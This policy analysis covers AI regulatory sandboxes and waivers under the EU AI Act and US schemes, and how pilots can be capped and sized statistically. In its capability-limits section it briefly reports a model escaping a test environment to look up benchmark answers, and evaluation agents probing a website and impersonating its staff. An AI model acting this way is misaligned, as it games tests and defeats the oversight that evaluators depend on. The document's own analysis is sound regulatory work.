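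**Research and laboratory testing.** Much early work needs no exemption, because the Act does not cover it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Another exclusion covers systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Other laws, such as data protection, still apply under both exclusions. The exclusion for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore does not apply when a developer tests a hiring tool on old or invented applications, but it can apply when the developer tests the tool on people who are applying for a job.

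**National sandboxes.** A developer that wants a regulator's help can apply to a sandbox. Under Article 57, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the developer and the authority agree on a plan for building and testing the system for a limited period before release. The plan may include tests on real people. If the authority finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the developer must reduce it, and the authority can suspend or end the test if no effective fix exists.

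Participants receive guidance and, at the end, an exit report on what they did and learned. Authorities that later check the product must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. That may save a company some time, but the product can still fail.

**Protection from fines.** Under the AI Act, authorities may not fine sandbox participants who follow the plan and official guidance in good faith, but private parties can still bring claims against them. The protection covers fines under other laws only if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. A developer that wants protection from data protection fines, which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, should therefore make sure the data protection authority takes an active part in its project.

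**Real-world testing outside a sandbox.** A developer can also test a high-risk system on the public without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60 (activemind.legal, *Article 60*), the developer must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products comply with the law. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise approval by silence.

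The test may last up to six months. The developer can extend it by another six without fresh approval if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why it needs more time. Participants must give informed consent. Springlex's *Article 61* (2024) lists what the developer has to tell them first, including the test's purpose, expected length and any inconvenience it may cause. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the developer to delete their data. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may negatively affect the participants.

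The developer must also ensure that people can reverse or disregard the system's outputs. For a hiring tool, this might mean that a recruiter can ignore the ranking and read the applications again. This is harder once the employer has filled the job, so a careful plan would have a person check the ranking before the final decision.

*Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the plan to describe the population, places and period that the test will cover, but sets no maximum number of participants. An authority that wants a total cap has to secure one in the plan. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, it may end up accepting the developer's number.

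**Tests of cars, aircraft and machinery.** Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended real-world testing to more kinds of products. The recitals give the aim as fostering innovation, subject to sufficient safeguards. One change brought AI in products such as medical devices and toys under Article 60. Another lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests for a second group of products, which includes cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery. A state that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, before using it.

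The new *Article 60a* applies most of the conditions in Article 60, including the time limit and the consent rules, but omits the requirement that people be able to reverse the system's outputs. The omission is understandable, since nobody can undo a car's braking after a collision. But it removes one of Article 60's main safeguards from the most physically dangerous tests, so the national frameworks will have to replace it with something like a safety driver, a closed route or a low speed limit. The developer and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval.

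### How much the AI Act relaxes

Article 3 of the Act defines real-world testing so that a test meeting all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60 does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service. The main high-risk requirements apply at the point of sale or use, so a developer can run the test before completing the formal assessment. If the developer breaks a condition, for example by failing to get consent, the exclusion no longer applies and the developer may have put an unassessed high-risk system into service.

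The Act thus lets a developer comply later but does not change the requirements. It gives no authority a general power to let a company sell a product that fails them. Authorities may use the "discretionary powers" mentioned in Article 57 only within the limits of the relevant law. Most duties such as documentation have probably not yet begun to apply to a system still under test. This explanation is more natural than some readers' view that the Act allows temporary departures from those duties.

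The protection from fines matters most when a developer follows official guidance that turns out to be wrong. It will have little effect until December 2027, because the high-risk duties will not apply to anyone before then.

Two narrower provisions do relax a rule. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are developing a system in the public interest in a field such as health or energy. They must keep the data in an isolated environment, not use it to make decisions about the people concerned, and delete it afterwards. Article 46 lets an authority allow the sale or use of a specific high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life or public security. This is the closest thing in the Act to an ordinary waiver, but it is meant for emergencies, not research.

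Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, contrasts the Act's sandboxes with those in financial technology. Financial regulators opened theirs to help companies deal with rules that did not fit their products, while national AI sandboxes are meant to help developers prepare to comply with a new law. A company that thinks the AI Act is wrong for its product will get little from an AI sandbox beyond a chance to influence the next version of the Act. Authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents, lessons learned and, where relevant, possible revisions to the Act. One drawback, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), is that a law designed for constant experiment and learning is also less stable.

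### Deadlines and the Council recommendation

The amending regulation, which took effect in late July, confirmed that the deadline for national sandboxes would move to 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas notes that the Council, where national governments meet, had asked for a deadline four months later. Only one national AI sandbox was working in May, and most countries were still far from ready. A country can meet its obligation by joining another country's sandbox if its own developers get equivalent coverage, which may be sensible for smaller states. The EU's AI Office may also run a sandbox for the systems it supervises, giving smaller companies priority.

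The practical rules took longer. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* describes draft rules for how the sandboxes should work, which were open for comment until 30 December 2025. Under the draft, small and medium-sized companies would take part for free, and authorities could recover their costs from larger ones.

The Council's recommendation of 4 December 2026 covers sandboxes of all kinds and allows for temporary exemptions. It asks governments to set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, liability and how a product moves from the sandbox to the market, according to the Council's statement, which The Brussels Times reported the same day. The recommendation also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and includes guidance on collecting and analysing results.

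None of this gives national authorities a new power to waive the AI Act. A recommendation is not binding in EU law. Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU legislation, notes that the Commission designed the proposal for areas EU legislation does not yet cover. The exemptions the proposal mentions would have to come from national law or from an EU statute that permits them. Divissenko nevertheless thinks the proposal was more ambitious than it looked, and describes it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If countries record which of their own rules obstruct useful products, and compare the results, they will have better grounds for changing those rules.

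### Three American waiver schemes

American schemes go further than the AI Act because they are meant to relax rules that would otherwise apply. Utah has one, and Texas created its own in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025). The SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a federal one.

| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
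| Rules it can relax | State rules named in an agreement | State laws and regulations, except the AI statute's own duties and bans | Federal regulations |
| Length | 12 months | Up to 36 months | Two years |
| Renewal | Two extensions of up to 12 months | For good cause | Up to four times, for ten years in total |
| Size limit | Set in each agreement | No fixed number | No fixed number |
| Who can refuse | The AI office or the agency responsible for the rule | The Department of Information Resources or any agency concerned | The responsible agency, but the White House science office can overrule it |
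| Status | In force | In force since 1 January 2026 | A proposal |

Utah and Texas can both allow a test to run for three years, but Utah's officials must decide twice during that time whether to continue it, while Texas can grant all three years at the start. An agency is more likely to look at the results if it has to approve each extension than if the exemption continues by default.

The Texas statute is clearer about which officials it restrains. During the test, the attorney general may not bring charges against the participant under a law that the state has waived for it, and state agencies may not punish the participant or suspend its licence for violating that law. These protections do not extend to federal enforcement, and an applicant must show that it complies with any federal AI law that applies. Companies also cannot use the sandbox to avoid the statute's bans on, for instance,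 AI systems designed to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A list of rules that cannot be waived is a good feature for any waiver law, because it settles in advance which requests the state should refuse, however persuasive the applicant.

Utah's statute is stricter about size because it requires every agreement to state limits on use. Texas officials can negotiate similar limits, but state law doesn't require them.

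Under the SANDBOX Act, a company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which would pass the request to each agency whose rules were involved. An agency that did not respond within 90 days would count as having no objection. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the director of OSTP, who could overrule the agency. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

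### AI Innovation Labs for financial firms

Section 10509 of the CLARITY Act, legislation mainly about digital assets, provides for "AI Innovation Labs" only at federal financial regulators. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the Act in July 2025. That month, Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced a separate bill for such labs, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act.

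Under the separate bill, a bank or other regulated firm would identify the rule hindering an AI project and propose another way to achieve the rule's purpose. If the regulator agreed, it would enforce the firm's alternative plan for that project instead of the rule. The firm would have to show that the project served the public interest and did not threaten the financial system.

Suppose a rule requires a bank to explain each refusal of credit in a certain form, and the bank's AI system cannot produce explanations in that form. The bank might propose a different kind of explanation and a human review for anyone who asks. This is better than a waiver because the customer gets something in place of the old protection. The risk is that the bank writes the first draft of its own rule, so the regulator needs staff who can tell whether the replacement protects customers as well as the original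 did, and a way to measure that protection during the test.

### The argument over broad waivers

In support of the SANDBOX Act, Cruz argues that rules written for older technology slow American developers, and that the United States must lead in AI if it wants its values to shape the technology. He has said that a sandbox is not a free pass. A company would sign a written agreement to reduce risks to health and consumers, and Congress would receive regular reports on which rules the government had waived. Lawmakers could use those reports to identify regulations that need rewriting, a use of waivers that ACUS also favours. Rounds and his co-sponsors similarly argue that the financial labs would let companies innovate while regulators learn.

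The Center for American Progress objects that the bill's waiver mechanism would be unprecedented. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has joined a coalition that also objects to this approach.

Federal agencies have granted waivers for decades, but it would be unusual for a White House office to be able to waive almost any kind of federal regulation over the objection of the agency that knows the rule. OSTP advises the president on science policy. It does not inspect factories or investigate injuries, and it would often be deciding on evidence that came mainly from the applicant. Its director also serves the president, so a company with political influence might get a waiver that the responsible agency had refused for good reasons.

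The ten-year maximum is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a test, since few pilots need a decade to show whether a rule is out of date. After ten years, ending the waiver would be about as difficult as banning an established product. The deadline for agencies adds to the problem, because an understaffed agency could lose its say by missing it. Article 60 of the AI Act also treats silence as approval, but for six-month tests with consenting participants and reversible results.

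The sponsors do have a point about coordination. A medical AI product may fall under several agencies, and a waiver from one is useless if another forbids the same activity. A single office could solve much of this problem by receiving applications, sending them to every agency concerned and following up until they answer, without needing the power to overrule any of them. Utah's AI office already does roughly this. It negotiates the agreement but needs the responsible agency's consent.

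### Waiving a statute or adjusting one provision

Once the legal power exists, the official must decide how much of the law to relax. Take a hypothetical state that wants to know whether an AI system can safely renew prescriptions. Its medical practice law requires a licensed clinician to approve each renewal. It also requires providers to keep records, protect patients' confidentiality and report serious injuries.

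The state could waive the whole law for the company, which is quick to write but removes the record-keeping and injury-reporting duties the state needs to supervise the pilot. Or it could adjust one provision for one task, so that during the pilot, the named system's approval counts as a clinician's approval for renewals of listed drugs. The rest of the law would still apply, including to anything else the company does.

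The narrow version also produces better evidence. If the state changes one requirement and errors rise, it has a good idea of where to look for the cause. If it suspends 20 at once, it may not be able to tell which of them had been preventing the errors, or which it could safely repeal. When six provisions block a company's product, adjusting only one will not help. The official can adjust all six, but should deal with each separately and record what it protects and what will replace it during the test.

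A simple way to keep relief narrow is to make the applicant identify the exact provision that forbids its product. The official can then check who has power over that provision and who else can enforce it. Sometimes the applicant will find no such provision because the law is merely unclear, and an interpretation will be enough.

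## Setting limits on users, spending and capability

After choosing which provision to relax, an official has to set limits on the company's pilot. For each proposed limit, the official should work out the worst outcome it allows and how much could be learned from the pilot.

### Total caps and per-person caps

A total cap limits how many cases can go wrong. A company can usually measure it by counting registrations or transactions, but what the number means depends on the unit. For example, Utah's signed agreement with Doctronic sets a threshold of 250 patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes human review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so on that reading physicians would check at least 2,250 renewals. A later Utah agreement, which lets the company Legion renew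 psychiatric prescriptions with AI, counts requests.

The number of requests can exceed the number of patients because many people take more than one drug. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, many Doctronic patients come back almost at once for a second or third prescription. If 250 patients make two requests each, physicians check 500 renewals before the first stage ends. These provide less evidence than 500 renewals from different people, since the same medical history can cause the system to make the same mistake twice.

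A per-person cap limits what each participant can lose, but limiting total losses also requires a cap on the number of participants. The prediction market PredictIt has operated under both. In its 2014 no-action letter, the CFTC's staff allowed up to 5,000 traders in each contract, and each could invest up to $850. Traders could therefore put at most $4.25 million into one contract. The staff were following an older model, the Iowa Electronic Markets, where up to 2,000 traders could invest $500 each. Adjusted for inflation, $500 in 1992 was worth almost exactly $850 in 2014. The staff also cited the low caps to explain why PredictIt threatened election integrity less than the much larger contracts of another exchange, Nadex, which the Commission had rejected in 2012.

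In July 2025 the CFTC's staff removed the limit on the number of traders. They also raised the investment limit to $3,500 to match the federal limit on contributions to a candidate's campaign, which is adjusted for inflation every two years. Adjusting the old investment limit for inflation since 2014 would have raised it to less than $1,200.

| Terms | Traders | Limit for each trader | Most that traders can invest in one contract |
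|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | 2,000 | $500 | $1 million |
| PredictIt, 2014 | 5,000 | $850 | $4.25 million |
| PredictIt, 2025, if 5,000 people trade | No limit | $3,500 | $17.5 million |
| PredictIt, 2025, if 100,000 people trade | No limit | $3,500 | $350 million |

The staff dropped the cap on the number of traders because it was distorting the data. PredictIt's lawyers told them that once a popular contract had 5,000 traders, nobody new could enter, trading dried up and the price stopped reflecting what people believed. A research market has good reason to avoid this. The staff also wrote that the investment limit would keep the market small, but it can't do that alone, because just 1,215 traders at the new limit could together invest more than the old rules allowed in a contract.

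If the worry is that someone will tamper with an election to win a bet, the per-person cap is probably the more important one, because it limits what any one person can gain. But it does so only indirectly, by limiting the stake. A contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins might cost 5 cents when the candidate looks hopeless, so $3,500 would buy 70,000 contracts and could pay $70,000, compared with $17,000 under the old limit. The cap also applies separately to each contract, and it depends on good identity checks because someone with several accounts can get around it.

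### Time, place and scope

A time limit restricts how long an unnoticed problem can continue. It is the easiest limit to measure, but it does not restrict growth, and an online service might go from 1,000 users to a million in its last month. Harm can also outlast the pilot. A patient who gets a 90-day renewal on the last day of the Doctronic agreement will take the drug for three months afterwards, but the company's final report is due within 30 days of the end. An agreement can cover this gap by requiring monitoring and reporting until the last prescription runs out.

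A geographical limit confines harm to an area that the regulator can watch. Doctronic may renew prescriptions only for Utah residents, through pharmacists licensed in the state. Software can keep a robotaxi inside a boundary, while an online service has to check users' addresses. But evidence from one place may not apply elsewhere. For example, driving on dry streets doesn't show how a robotaxi would cope with snow.

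A scope limit restricts the tasks or cases that the exemption covers. Doctronic's system may renew prescriptions for 191 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle a controlled substance. The ban on controlled substances reduces the risk of abuse, but it does much less to limit how much harm a mistake can do. The 191 drugs include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding if the patient has started another drug that interacts with them. To limit such harm, an official could rank drugs by the damage a wrong renewal might do and admit the most dangerous ones last.

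Legion's scope is narrower. It covers maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. The system must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. This kind of limit fails when the system cannot detect that a case is out of scope. For example, if a patient does not mention a pregnancy, the system may still renew the prescription.

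### How many cases a pilot needs

A pilot that ends without any harm has not shown that the risk is zero. The rule of three gives the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably consistent with such a result. Suppose every case has the same chance p of causing harm, and the cases are independent. The chance that n cases in a row cause no harm is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

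(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read about an operation with no complications or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. They state the rule for samples of more than 30.

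| Cases without harm | Rate of harm still possible | Harmed patients per million renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The first two rows match the ends of Utah's first two stages, which cover 250 cases and then another 1,000. Even if the system harmed no patients in those 1,250 cases, it could still harm about one patient in 420.

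The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the pilot. If 10 of the 250 patients took a particular blood thinner and none were harmed, the upper bound for patients on that drug is 26%, using the exact equation because ten is too few for the rule of three. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If patients and doctors report only half of all injuries, a rate of about 2.4% is still possible after 250 cases with no report. Shared flaws weaken the evidence further because the cases are then not independent.

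An official should not treat the upper bound as a forecast, because the actual rate could be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later decisions. A regulator who used the bound as a forecast would predict 12,000 injuries per million renewals from a pilot in which nobody was hurt. The paper instead recommends starting with an estimate based on everything already known about the risk, then updating it. If an official's earlier evidence is equivalent to seeing about one injury in 2,000 cases, then 250 cases without an injury lower the estimate to about one in 2,250. The estimate changes little because 250 cases provide little evidence about rare harm.

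The need for evidence can conflict with the need to contain harm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the worst outcome of a bad renewal costs $20,000, and that the state could accept a total loss of $20 million if every case failed. That allows a cap of 1,000 renewals, which can rule out a rate of harm above 0.3%. To rule out 1 in 10,000 the state would need 30,000 renewals and would risk $600 million. In general, to rule out a rate r when each failure costs at most L and the state can bear a total loss of W, the cap has to satisfy

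3/r ≤ cap ≤ W/L

If 3/r is larger than W/L, no cap can both allow enough cases for the desired evidence and keep losses within the limit. The state can then accept weaker evidence or reduce the loss from each failure. Human review before a prescription goes out reduces that loss, because a physician can catch a mistake before it causes harm. A state can therefore allow many more reviewed cases than unreviewed ones. But a reviewed pilot mostly measures how often the physician and the system agree, rather than how often patients come to harm.

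### Passing an agreement test

Under Legion's agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's system to agree with physicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which physicians review in advance. The rate must be above 99% for the next 1,000 requests, which physicians review afterwards. Doctronic's agreement also requires advance review of the first 250 cases and tracks how often physicians agree, but it sets no minimum rate.

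Agreement on 245 of 250 requests is exactly 98%, so Legion needs at least 246 and can afford no more than four disagreements. If the system's true rate of disagreement is d, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) × d^k × (1 − d)^(250 − k), for k = 0 to 4

where C(250, k) is the number of ways of choosing k requests out of 250. The second stage works the same way, with at most nine disagreements in 1,000.

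| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

A system with true agreement of 97%, which is below the standard, still passes the first stage about one time in eight. The second stage would almost certainly fail it, but by then the prescriptions have gone out. A system with true agreement of 99% fails the second stage more often than it passes, so a company that wants to be confident of passing needs a system noticeably better than the pass mark.

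Doctronic's early results show that a system's chance of passing Legion's first stage depends on how agreement is defined. Over the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information, such as a lab result, in the other 9%. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Counting a case as agreement if either physician approved the renewal raised the figure to 97%. A system with Doctronic's record would have almost no chance of passing Legion's first stage by the first count and about a 13% chance by the second.

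The higher figure has some merit. In most of the disputed cases the second physician saw no need for the extra information, so the first may have been more cautious. If competent physicians disagree in 5% of cases, even an ideal system can't reach 98% agreement with each of them. But the method could only raise the figure, because the second physician reviewed the cases where the first had objected and did not look for mistakes in the cases the first had approved. A fairer method would send the second physician a random sample of both.

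A high agreement rate can also coexist with poor safety. Doctronic's physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new heart drug, the physician might agree to the renewal without knowing about the drug. A physician who has approved 200 recommendations in a row may also read the next one less carefully. An agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight, whether it concerns an overdue blood test or a potentially fatal interaction.

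Utah has partly addressed this by looking at severity. Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to analyze the cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed, and sent the results to the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that none of the cases rated higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The ratings are more informative than the percentage alone, but they cover only the mistakes that a reviewer noticed. Finding the others requires tracking what happened to the patients.

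### How long 2,500 robotaxis must drive

The same arithmetic applies to vehicles, where the harm that matters most is very rare. The U.S. Code's *49 USC 30113* sets the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reports that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox won an exemption under this limit in July 2026 for cars with no steering wheel. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) calls the exemption an industry first.

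A fleet of 2,500 robotaxis that each drive 40,000 miles a year would cover 100 million miles a year. Human drivers in the United States have recently been involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. If that rate is 1.2, then by the rule of three the fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012 miles, or 250 million, without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. That would take two and a half years. If the company instead started with no cars, added 2,500 a year at a steady pace and kept them all on the road, it would take about two years and three months.

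That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would still average one or two deaths over 250 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. A single death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, or four years. For an 80% chance of passing, the same fleet would need a test of about 1.6 billion miles, which would take 16 years. The national rate also includes country roads and drunk drivers, so a city robotaxi may need to beat a lower figure.

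A disaster is much easier to detect with a cap of 2,500. If the fleet were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would cause about 12 deaths a year, and the chance of no deaths in the first three months would be only 5%. Regulators can also learn faster from more common events. If human drivers cause a type of injury once every million miles, three million miles without one would be enough, and the fleet drives that far in 11 days. An agency can therefore use injuries and near misses to decide whether the pilot should continue, but it shouldn't claim that two years without a death show the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers.

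Congress has treated other vehicle exemptions differently. A small manufacturer may sell up to 325 exempt replica cars a year, while the U.S. Code sets no number for vehicles used in research and demonstrations and lets the transport department choose the terms. An agency with that freedom could cap miles instead of vehicles and raise the cap as results came in, without waiting for Congress.

### Why a fixed spending cap loosens

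A spending cap works well when money is the thing at risk, as it is for PredictIt's traders. It is a poor way to limit the use of an AI system, because the price of AI falls so quickly. The number of uses a budget can buy is

uses = budget ÷ cost per use

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a regulator sets a fixed budget and the company pays the going price, the same money will buy about 13 times as many uses after one year and 169 times as many after two.

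For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. Under a $10,000 spending cap, a company could have asked the first model about 33,000 questions and the second about 25 million. If each answer had the same small chance of causing harm, the expected harm possible under the cap would have grown about 750-fold.

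Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year when that level is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. A spending cap therefore loosens fastest for the newest abilities, which regulators understand least. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Even at 5-fold, a fixed budget would buy 25 times as many uses after two years. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI in practice.

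A spending cap can seem to work while human labour makes up most of the cost. Suppose a physician's review costs $5 per renewal and the AI costs 5 cents. A 13-fold fall in the price of the AI barely changes the total. But when the pilot moves to a stage without individual review, the cost of a renewal drops from about $5 to less than a cent, and the same budget covers more than a thousand times as many renewals. A regulator could cut the budget every quarter to keep up with prices, but capping the number of renewals is simpler.

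### Limits on capability

A capability limit restricts what a system is able to do, whereas a scope limit restricts only what a company may do with it, even if the system can do much more. Officials can write capability limits in several ways, most of which become outdated quickly.

The simplest capability limit is a **task list**, which names what the system may do and forbids everything else, as Doctronic's agreement does. A list is easy to read and to check against the company's records, but a general-purpose model keeps its other abilities even if the contract leaves them out. In Utah, an outside team that tried to misuse Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to ordinary users, and that hard stops would prevent unauthorised supplies of controlled drugs.

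An agreement can also name a **model version**. This matters for both safety and evidence, because 250 clean cases with one version may be weak evidence about the next. The parties to Doctronic's agreement expect the system to keep changing, with regular updates and feedback from clinical results. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, after physicians judged 31% of its referrals to them overly cautious. That might help patients, but it would make the earlier rate of physician agreement out of date. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a similar warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

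The rule could allow urgent safety fixes at once and require the company to report them. For any other change that could affect decisions, the company would rerun a fixed set of test cases and go back to full human review for a set number of renewals. This would be better than freezing the model for a year, which would ensure that all the evidence came from one version but prevent the company from fixing a dangerous fault.

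A regulator could instead admit only models trained with less than a set amount of **computing power**. Developers can calculate this before training a model, which is useful for dangerous abilities, but the limit goes out of date in two ways. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a limit set at today's frontier would exclude the best models within months. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the amount required falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, an ability that takes 10^25 operations to train this year would take about 6 × 10^23 next year, well under a limit meant to exclude it.

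The most direct method is a ceiling on a **test score**, such as the share of hacking tasks a model can complete. The recent experience of the Chinese company Moonshot shows how hard it can be to stay under one. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

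| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Much of its remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, since a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs can also find bugs to exploit. The cuts make less difference to an attacker who can try several targets. With three similar targets and independent results, the attacker has a 99.3% chance of breaking into at least one using the released model, compared with 99.9% using the uncut model.

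The jump from K3 also shows a weakness in the other limits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training. An exemption for "Kimi K3 and its updates" might therefore have covered the new model, which might also have stayed under a cap that counted only the computing power used in initial training.

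Test scores are flawed too, because a high score may not reflect ability or guarantee useful work. Constantin notes that K3 escaped a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) summarises a November trial of six models on real tasks from its own staff. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An official who wants to cap a dangerous ability should use several tests, run by someone other than the developer, and set the ceiling low enough to allow for error.

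Where the company hosts the system, limits on **tool access** are usually more dependable, because nobody has to estimate what the model can do. A prescribing system needs to read a patient's drug history and send a renewal to a pharmacy. If the pharmacy connection rejects any drug outside the approved list and any dose that differs from the previous prescription, a very capable model can prescribe no more through it than a weak one. The limit fails if the model finds another route. In October 2026, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. The official should therefore ask for a list of every system the model can reach, including the open internet, and have someone independent try to get past the restrictions before the first patient uses it.

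## Requiring research and stopping participants from gaming the terms

Limits on size and capability can keep a pilot small, but they don't ensure that anyone learns from it. The company gets permission to operate on the first day, and that is what it most wants. After that, research costs it money and might give the regulator a reason to end the exemption. A regulator who wants evidence therefore has to make the permission depend on the company producing it.

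Many pilots do not require research. CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note based on a Brussels workshop and written comments from specialists, records the objection that sandboxes typically lack a research question, a hypothesis or a method that would give reproducible results. The contributor who raised it did not want sandboxes to imitate laboratories, and thought it would be enough if applicants named the issue their project would help clarify, capable officials had time to investigate it, and policymakers heard the lessons.

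That may be enough for a sandbox that only gives advice. A regulator that removes a legal protection should ask for more, because the people who lose the protection bear a risk so that others can learn.

### What makes a research condition bind

The regulator should set the research question before the pilot starts. Otherwise the company can measure many things and report only those that turned out well. If it tracks 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a falsely good result, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one. There is some evidence from medicine that this matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large, publicly funded American trials, mostly on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Other things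 changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

The pilot also needs a comparison. If 2% of patients in a prescribing pilot have a medication problem within 90 days, the regulator can't judge that figure without knowing how often the same thing happens when clinicians renew prescriptions. Assigning patients to the two groups at random gives the fairest comparison. Suppose both groups really have the same rate of problems, p, and the regulator wants to rule out an increase larger than δ. Each group then needs about

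n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

patients. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is worse by δ, and an 80% chance of passing one that is just as good as a clinician. With p at 2% and δ at one percentage point, each group needs about 3,100 patients. Halving δ quadruples the number. An official should do this sum before setting the total cap, since a cap of 1,000 patients could not answer the question.

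Somebody other than the company should decide what to measure and how. Doctronic's agreement rate in Utah, for example, was 91% by one definition and 97% by another. Both figures were accurate, but a company that chose the definition after seeing the data would have a reason to pick the one that gave the higher rate. CybeRights Center also suggests measuring how often human overseers detect errors and how often they override the system, which would help show whether they were paying attention.

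The regulator needs the underlying records, not just the company's summary. By the rule of three, an auditor who checks 150 randomly chosen records and finds no errors can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% are wrong. But to find cases the company left out of its records, the auditor needs a second source, such as pharmacy records.

Bad results have to be published too. Several contributors to the CybeRights Center note valued failures most, because failures show which safeguards did not work. One contributor would let almost any sandbox result inform policy but would not let failed cases support weaker rules. That limit seems right when a company has merely failed to comply, since a rule can be both hard to follow and necessary. A stronger argument for relaxing a rule would be that people were just as safe without it, which a pilot with a comparison group can test.

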